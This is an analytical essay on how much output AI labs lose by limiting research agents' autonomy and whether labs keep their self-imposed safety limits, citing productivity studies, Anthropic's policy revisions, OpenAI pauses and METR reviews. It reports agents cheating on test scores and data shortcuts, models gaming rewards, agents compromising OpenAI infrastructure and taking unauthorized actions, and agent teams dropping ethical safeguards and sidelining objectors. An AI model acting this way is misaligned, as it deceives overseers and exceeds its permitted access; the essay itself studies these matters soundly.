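The ratio of 0.97 to 0.23, about four, compares agents with people, so it doesn't measure how much more unrestricted agents produce. The people also had a narrower job. They tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect practising on the test.

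The side experiments say more about limits, because they varied how much direction the agents received.

| Arrangement | Best score on the chat task |
|---|---|
| Two researchers tuning earlier methods | 0.23 |
| Nine agents, each with a different vague starting direction | 0.97 |
| Nine agents with no starting direction | Almost three times the researchers' score |
| Agents following a fixed workflow | Lower than with no workflow; no score published |
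| Agents choosing from detailed ideas that Claude wrote in advance | Much lower than with vague directions; no score published |

The fixed workflow had agents propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a small test and then train in full, which pushed them into full training too early. Without it, they often ran a small experiment first to check whether an idea's main assumption was true, and dropped the idea if it wasn't. Wen and colleagues describe this result as preliminary, but it suggests that a laboratory can lose output by prescribing how an assistant works, even if the assistant never has to wait.

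However, giving agents more freedom in one respect, the choice of what to try, made them produce less. The researchers suggested that one agent try tools for examining a model's internals, that another try giving some training examples more weight, and so on. Agents without such suggestions soon settled on a few similar approaches. Their best score was below 0.69, so a few sentences of human guidance raised the result by at least 40%.

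None of these experiments tested approvals or reviews, but the agents' working hours allow a rough estimate of their effect. Each of the nine agents worked for about 89 hours. If they had all stopped for two hours a day while someone read their notes, each would have lost at most 10 hours, for an output gap of about 1.13. Reviews of that length seem realistic, because Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. Requiring approval for every action would have reduced output much more. An agent that can work only while someone is at a desk has 40 hours in five working days, which gives a gap of at least 2.2 before counting the time spent on approvals.

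### How much of the result held up

The agents cheated in ways the team had not predicted. Besides extracting test answers from changes in their scores, they found shortcuts in the data. On a mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a programming task, where the student had to judge whether code was right, agents ran the code to get the answer. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model, since some models were right more often than others.

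Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. The agents worked freely, but the published score depended on people inspecting their methods afterwards. Capping the number of submissions was a poor substitute for inspection because it suppressed the cheating only when the cap was around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

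The team then tested the two best methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. The best scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

In the last test, Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task and applied it to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The model improved by half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. They tried only one method and suspect that they applied it too crudely, so this is weak evidence that the agents' ideas are useless at full scale. Still, the fourfold improvement in scores has so far led to no clear improvement in Claude.

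Anthropic also calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because a single number measures success. Bowkis and colleagues argue that most alignment research lacks such a measure. A capability researcher can train a model, score it and adjust the training, but an alignment researcher cannot safely release a dangerous model to see whether it does harm. She has to use substitutes such as honesty tests and then judge how much they reveal. A laboratory could count the reports its assistants produced on such work but would struggle to tell how many were right.

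Producing more reports could also raise the share that contain undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more mistakes when they have to hurry through a large volume of AI research. In a hypothetical case, a limited assistant produces ten findings a month, and one in ten is wrong. Reviewers have time to catch 80% of the errors, so they miss 0.2 a month on average. An unrestricted assistant produces 100 findings a month with the same error rate. The same reviewers, now rushed, catch 30% of the errors and miss seven a month, which is 35 times as many undetected errors from ten times the output.

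The problem would grow if agents also began to design the tests. Researchers now define a score and agents try to raise it. If an agent proposed a flawed measure of honesty that passed review, every method agents later developed to raise it would inherit the flaw.

### When the extra output is the problem

A laboratory that removes limits will often run agents in teams, because teams let one person start far more work than she could follow. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks were to write a business proposal, and were based on cases in which American regulators had accused a company of breaking the law. The other two were software projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics, which the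 researchers measured mainly against Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

One project was to build a program that would recommend news articles and attract as many views as possible. Some of the articles were false, and these drew more views on average. Single agents usually added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, but teams almost never did. In a team, a manager agent split the job into parts, and the team tended to drop any concern that wasn't written into one of them. Some agents raised ethical objections on the business tasks, but their colleagues ignored the objections and stopped including those agents in emails.

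The result depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the teams' lead over single agents on business goals in the consulting tasks shrank from 0.55 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their ethical shortfall shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05. The differences also shrank on a medical task, but in the news task the gap stayed as large as before. The OpenAI models showed no consistent difference between teams and single agents.

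In the consulting tasks, the teams' advantage shrank along with the misconduct, so much of their extra success probably came from proposals that a more careful model would not have made. A laboratory that measured only business results would have recorded the improvement in ethics as a loss of output. The experiment compared teams with single agents and included no alignment research tasks, so it does not measure the output gap. But the result is a reason to check what the extra work is before counting it in favour of looser limits.

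### What the companies' own figures measure

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures running time, not output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours per eight-hour human day. The total includes agents that ran in parallel and the helpers they started. Time spent on failed attempts counts the same as time spent on successful ones.

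OpenAI acknowledges that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as its use of agents has grown. It also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had much more computing power by then.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, use of Claude Code grew much faster than developers' output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

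OpenAI's figures on human help are more relevant to limits. People intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If all those interventions were essential, agents working alone would have completed fewer than half as many. The true loss is probably smaller, since some interventions may only have saved time. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took or what they changed, and it left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Its researchers also chose when to step in, whereas a compulsory review every few hours would often come when the agent needed no help.

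OpenAI has also published some evidence on how much restrictions reduce research. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall because those models already used much more computing power. The restriction applied to where one model could run, not to how long agents could work alone, and experiments on other models may have been less valuable. But a laboratory that counts only the activity a limit stops will overestimate how much work the limit prevents if people and computers can move to something else.

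Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in its code output. This figure does not separate the effect of looser limits from that of better models, or show how much of the code advanced the company's research.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The laboratory's internal figures, quoted by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), suggest one reason. By September, AI was responsible for 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of pull requests were autonomous, meaning they took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the rest, people set the direction, corrected the agent repeatedly or rewrote important parts themselves.

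About seven weeks after that report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Google released four of them between 13 October and 18 November. Both accounts could be true. AI may have begun to speed up research after the period the report covered, or it may have helped the company turn existing research into products faster. Kavukcuoglu also has a commercial reason to credit the company's technology.

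Tracking progress in AI capabilities is a slow way to find out how much more unrestricted agents produce. METR (2026) points out that this progress becomes visible only once a finished model has the new abilities, and that analysts must then separate AI's contribution from those of people and computing power. Accounts of individual discoveries are available sooner, but METR considers them biased towards successes.

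### Programmers before and after they let go

The best evidence on moving from supervised to unsupervised agents comes from programming. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that finish tasks alone. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when developers had less access to AI.

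The effects shrank at each step towards a finished product. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three generations.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

With autocomplete and supervised agents, developers made 2.4 times as many commits as without AI. Adding unsupervised agents raised this to 2.8 times, an increase of about 17%. The increase in releases was smaller. Supervised agents alone raised releases by 20%, and autocomplete, supervised agents and unsupervised agents together raised them by 30%, so unsupervised agents added no more than about 8%.

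These are the closest available figures for how much more unrestricted agents produce in ordinary work, and they are low. But developers who adopted unsupervised agents kept their other tools and may have given the agents only a small part of their work. People also still reviewed the results before merging them, so the figures show the effect of not supervising each step, rather than of not checking the work at all. The data ends before the strongest models of late 2026 appeared.

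Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effects to the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and what people do with it. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value this low means that the two are mostly needed together. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished output is

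Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of AI-written code, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises Y by 26%, and no further increase in A can add even another percentage point.

New apps appeared faster in most of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of them had almost no users. The apps may have been poor, or people may have needed more time to find them.

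He and colleagues found larger gains inside a single company, where pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold. They attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI after comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month, but two stricter methods give much smaller estimates. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, a result that could be chance. Alignment researchers write a lot of new experimental code, so their gains may be closer to 44%, at least in programming.

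### Why the gap depends on what agents can do

A formula brings these findings together. Let p be the share of a laboratory's work that agents can do, measured by the time it would take people, and let s be how many times faster agents do it. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Readers of *Cyborgism* applied a special case of this rule to research, assuming that the AI did its share instantly.

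If a job takes a person 12 hours and an unrestricted agent one hour, s is 12. A limited agent that does the same hour of work but spends three more waiting for approvals and reviews takes four hours, which cuts s to 3.

| Share of work agents can do (p) | Speed-up without limits (s = 12) | Speed-up with limits (s = 3) | Output gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 0.60 | 2.22 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
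| 0.95 | 7.74 | 2.73 | 2.84 |

The limits make agents four times slower in every row, but this has little effect on the overall pace when people do most of the work. The first row is close to DeepMind's share of autonomous pull requests. This reading of the figure is pessimistic, since agents also save time on work that needs more instruction, but it shows how a laboratory could use AI for nearly all its code and still work at about the same pace overall.

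In the last row, the work that agents can't do takes 5% of the original time. Unrestricted agents add about 8% for their own share, and limited agents add about 32%. With limits, waiting for people is now the largest part of the process. At the private cost of 0.05 from the two-laboratory example, the gap makes dropping the limits worthwhile once agents can do about half the work.

The type of limit matters as much as p does. If the laboratory replaced its approvals and reviews with a half-hour approval of a plan, the job would take 1.5 hours and s would be 8. The gap would fall from 2.84 to 1.31 at p = 0.95, and it would be 1.06 at p = 0.6.

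The formula also assumes that people and agents take turns. A researcher can often review one job while other agents continue with theirs, which reduces the time lost to waiting. The formula also treats everything the agents finish as equally valuable, so it measures the speed of work rather than the full output gap.

### Visible output and useful output

To get from one to the other, a laboratory would have to know how much of the work holds up:

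useful gap = visible gap × (share of unrestricted work that holds up / share of limited work that holds up)

If 60% of the unrestricted agents' results survive later checks, compared with 90% of the limited agents' results, a visible output ratio of 2.84 becomes a useful output ratio of 1.89. A visible ratio of 1.33 becomes 0.89, which puts the laboratory with limits ahead. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones for alignment research. The correction may also be too small, because it counts wrong results as merely worthless, and a wrong safety result could do harm.

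Managers can count the extra experiments and pull requests from unrestricted agents the next morning, but they may take months to discover that a method fails on a larger model, and they may never discover a flaw in a safety argument. Wen and colleagues learned unusually quickly whether their agents' methods held up because they immediately tested them on new tasks and on a commercial model. Most companies report productivity figures without such a test.

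The benefit of removing limits could also be underestimated. Agents that work without interruption may try ideas that a reviewer would have dismissed, and several of the nine agents succeeded with approaches the researchers had expected to fail. A laboratory that counted only the results its reviewers approved in advance would not know what it had missed. Removing limits can also free researchers to work on harder problems, which a count of the agents' work would not include.

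### Why better models may widen the gap

Better models can do a larger share of the work, which moves a laboratory to a lower row of the table. As p approaches 1, the gap approaches 4, the full difference in speed between limited and unrestricted agents.

They also work faster, which makes a fixed delay matter more, as Branwen argued. If the agent in the example needed half an hour instead of an hour, s would rise to 24 without limits, but only from 3 to about 3.4 with them, because the job would still take three and a half hours. At p = 0.95, the gap would grow from 2.84 to 3.65.

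Physical constraints limit this. As 凤凰网 notes, a large training run takes months, and new data centres and chips take years, however quickly agents write code. If 30% of the time in a research project goes to computing that neither people nor agents can speed up, p cannot exceed 0.7, and the gap in the example cannot exceed 1.49. That ceiling is lower for research on the largest models than for small experiments such as those by Wen and colleagues, in which each training run took less than two hours.

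A laboratory could also offset the effect by reviewing less often, but it would need evidence that serious mistakes have become rarer rather than harder to see. That evidence is hard to get in alignment research, and a laboratory under pressure from a growing, visible gap may not wait for it.

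## Whether laboratories have kept the limits they set themselves

A laboratory under pressure can end a limit by breaking its own rule or by rewriting it. Anthropic has rewritten a well-known rule, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have paused some of their training when no law required it. These cases show what companies do when safety slows them down, but most concern training or releasing models, so they are only indirect evidence about limits on the autonomy of research agents.

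### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It consisted largely of conditional commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. If it couldn't do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog.

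Anthropic carried out the part of the policy that first required action. In May 2025 it activated a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including classifiers that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It later called the cost to the company reasonable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. The company kept its ASL-3 safeguards but moved more demanding ones to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. One of these is a security standard designed to stop foreign governments from stealing a model. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it does not treat as binding.

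Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it had not made sense to "make unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues more fully that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but it gave up the pledge because it expected to fall behind. A self-imposed limit can therefore end before any competitor has gained from ignoring it.

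Competition was only one of the reasons. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated. Claude passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

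### Is an honest retreat better than a doubtful pledge?

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause, but came to see the change more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the pledge but avoid pausing by using an exception in the old policy, which would tempt it to understate the risks. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about its models. They prefer the third option, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

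But Williams and Freund also think that without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. Williams and Freund suggest promises it could have made without waiting for competitors, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals.

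The argument from honesty is a good reason for a company not to make promises it doesn't expect to keep. But many people had understood the old pledge as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Some of them now have less confidence in its new commitments. According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not give in to temptation. Anthropic could always rewrite the old pledge, so it never bound the company in that way.

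### The threshold closest to research assistants

Version 3.0 also changed a rule about models that can do the work of AI researchers. Under the previous version, once a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with its own goals and explaining how it had reduced them.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. In its record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic no longer commits to making an affirmative case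 at that point, although it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to avoid the requirement. The company had already promised to report on the sabotage risk of its most capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and the Risk Reports continue some of that work. Still, the change put the formal requirement further off just as Anthropic was finding it hard to show that the requirement did not yet apply.

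In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the new threshold refers to a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. A laboratory could therefore give its AI assistants enough freedom to double each researcher's output without reaching the threshold, if slow training runs and scarce computing held back overall progress. Anthropic also stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

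Version 3.2, also in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, more power over outside reviews. The Trust can now request a review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

### Exceptions for what competitors do

Even the old pledge allowed exceptions. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to argue for government action if it did so.

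Before version 3.0, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will add the stricter ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards when the cost is similar.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have included similar exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted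 similar ones.

Such exceptions would be hard to apply to research assistants, because competitors cannot see one another's internal agents, and a laboratory might loosen its limits in response to a rumour. OpenAI's condition that it must announce any change would help, because a competitor could then correct a false rumour before loosening its own limits in response.

### OpenAI's pause and where the computing went

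On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

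The company reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, and gave priority to safety and alignment work when moving jobs to more secure environments. This shows that a laboratory can impose a limit on everyone and lift it first for people working on safety, which avoids some of the harm of limiting only alignment assistants.

On 7 August, OpenAI added restrictions because preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack capabilities. Its Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. The framework set no fixed delay, so the short interval does not show that OpenAI rushed the safeguards, but OpenAI itself judged when they were good enough.

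The effect on computing shows how work can shift to other models when one is limited. Astra's use fell by 59.2%, but other models absorbed about 85% of that drop, so total use fell by only about 2%. Based on OpenAI's percentages, other models must have been using about 290 units of computing for every 100 used by Astra-class models. Astra then fell to 41 units while the others rose to about 340, reducing Astra's share from about 25% to 11%.

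These numbers cover one week and one type of training. Use of Astra had also fallen before 7 August because of the July restrictions, and most of its remaining runs were tests of safety and security improvements. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some work to other models, though researchers' accounts support that explanation.

Whether the limit worked depends on what it was for. If OpenAI wanted to keep a dangerous model inside secure environments, it lost little when researchers used other models elsewhere. If it had wanted to slow its research as a whole, that shift would have defeated much of the purpose. The same distinction applies to limits on research assistants. A laboratory that distrusts only its newest model may be safer if researchers use an older one they understand better. But if the laboratory wants a person to check the research, the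 limit has to cover every agent that could do the work.

The shift also made the restriction easier to keep, because researchers still had experiments to run and expensive processors did not sit idle. Anyone designing an autonomy limit faces a trade-off, since a limit that lets work move elsewhere easily will meet less resistance but may also achieve less.

### Restraint without a pledge

Anthropic also slowed down in 2026, after dropping its promise to do so. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts) for about a month. It had been creating environments faster than it could check them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. Anthropic allowed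 them back only after fixing them.

Anthropic made a similar choice in February, when it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In the spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

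After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic paused training only in higher-risk environments. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review or a better classifier for detecting escape attempts. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing parts of their work, but neither was stopping.

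These decisions show that a company with strong competitors can give up some speed without a formal pledge. They also had practical benefits for Anthropic. A flawed environment can teach a model to cheat, which makes it less safe and a worse product, and better security protects the company's own systems. The commercial benefit of limits on research assistants is less obvious.

### Rules for agents inside the laboratories

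The companies' published measures for internal agents mostly concern monitoring and access. Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or with auto mode's classifiers, and it uses software to review changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also covers checks of agents' activity after the fact and protection of the files that contain its models.

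OpenAI requires monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this requirement to all tool use. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies widely. If computing power were the only constraint, a laboratory without such monitoring could do 1.2 times as much of this work. In the earlier example of two laboratories, a private cost of 0.05 made limits worth keeping until the output gap reached 1.22. By that measure, even monitoring that uses this much computing power could narrowly survive competition.

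One provision of Anthropic's policy addresses autonomy more directly, requiring the company to cover an unreleased model in a Risk Report if it uses that model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This only requires disclosure, so the company can comply while letting agents run for as long as it likes. The monitoring and access measures described here also do not set a number of hours after which a person must review an agent's work. They resemble the third of the four kinds of autonomy limit, restrictions on what an agent can reach, much more than a horizon limit.

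Exceptions can also arise without an announced policy change. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a disclosure in the August report about unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. At the end of that month, Anthropic was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection than its rules required.

### What METR was able to check

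METR has had unusual access to Anthropic, so its reviews are a good guide to what outsiders can verify. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in an earlier review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support that claim.

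*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is METR's assessment of another part of the August report. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Their best guess was that the risk had been low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that readers of the public version could not see.

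Anthropic had the right to veto METR's earlier review but made no redactions. On 15 October it began a closer arrangement, giving six people from METR company computers, office space, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

More access did not make all the evidence public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and indicate what kinds of evidence it had left out. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk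 from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

That disagreement matters for any limit that takes effect at a threshold, because a company and an outside evaluator can look at much of the same private evidence and still disagree about whether the limit should apply. Other companies cannot see the evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

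In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are often too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that competitors can copy useful methods, independent scientists can join the debate and everyone can judge the investigators. A rule that no agent may work for more than 48 hours without review would at least be more precise than a claim that risk is low.

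Companies other than Anthropic have also begun to give some kind of access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside AI companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part voluntarily.

### Why some limits lasted longer than others

The clearest difference between the limits that companies kept and the pledge that Anthropic dropped is their cost. The table compares five of them.

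| Limit | Cost to the company | What set it off | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Possibly a halt with no fixed end | A capability threshold that proved hard to judge | Anthropic removed it before reaching the higher levels |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | "Reasonable", by its own account | A capability threshold, applied as a precaution | Anthropic kept them in version 3.0 |
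| Anthropic's freeze on training environments | About a month without changes | Faulty environments and an overstretched review system | Anthropic ended it after rebuilding the system |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks for its latest models | A security incident | OpenAI resumed some work under stronger controls |
| OpenAI's restrictions on Astra | Little change in total computing use | Preliminary evidence of dangerous capabilities | Researchers moved some work to other models |

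A two-week pause is about 4% of a year. A limit that reduced research output by a fifth would lose companies the equivalent of more than ten weeks of research every year, even if each delay seemed small. Companies' willingness to pause is therefore weak evidence that they would accept such a limit. The ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI's monitoring are a better comparison because they impose a continuing burden, which both companies have accepted so far.

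Whether a laboratory keeps a limit also depends on what triggers it. OpenAI did not have to debate whether agents had compromised its systems, but Anthropic struggled to decide whether its models had crossed some of its thresholds. A laboratory could avoid that difficulty by requiring review after a fixed number of hours, whatever the model's abilities, but managers would then have no dramatic event to remind them why they were accepting the delay.

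Partly because Anthropic's pledge was public, journalists reported its reversal immediately and the company had to defend its reasons. The prospect of such scrutiny was not enough to preserve the pledge. A laboratory that loosened an unpublished rule for its research agents would face much less criticism, perhaps only from its own staff.

In every case in the table, the company could waive the limit itself, and so, in effect, could some of the employees who applied it. After the April freeze, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. Those environments stayed in use longer than they should have, although the company had not relaxed its rule.
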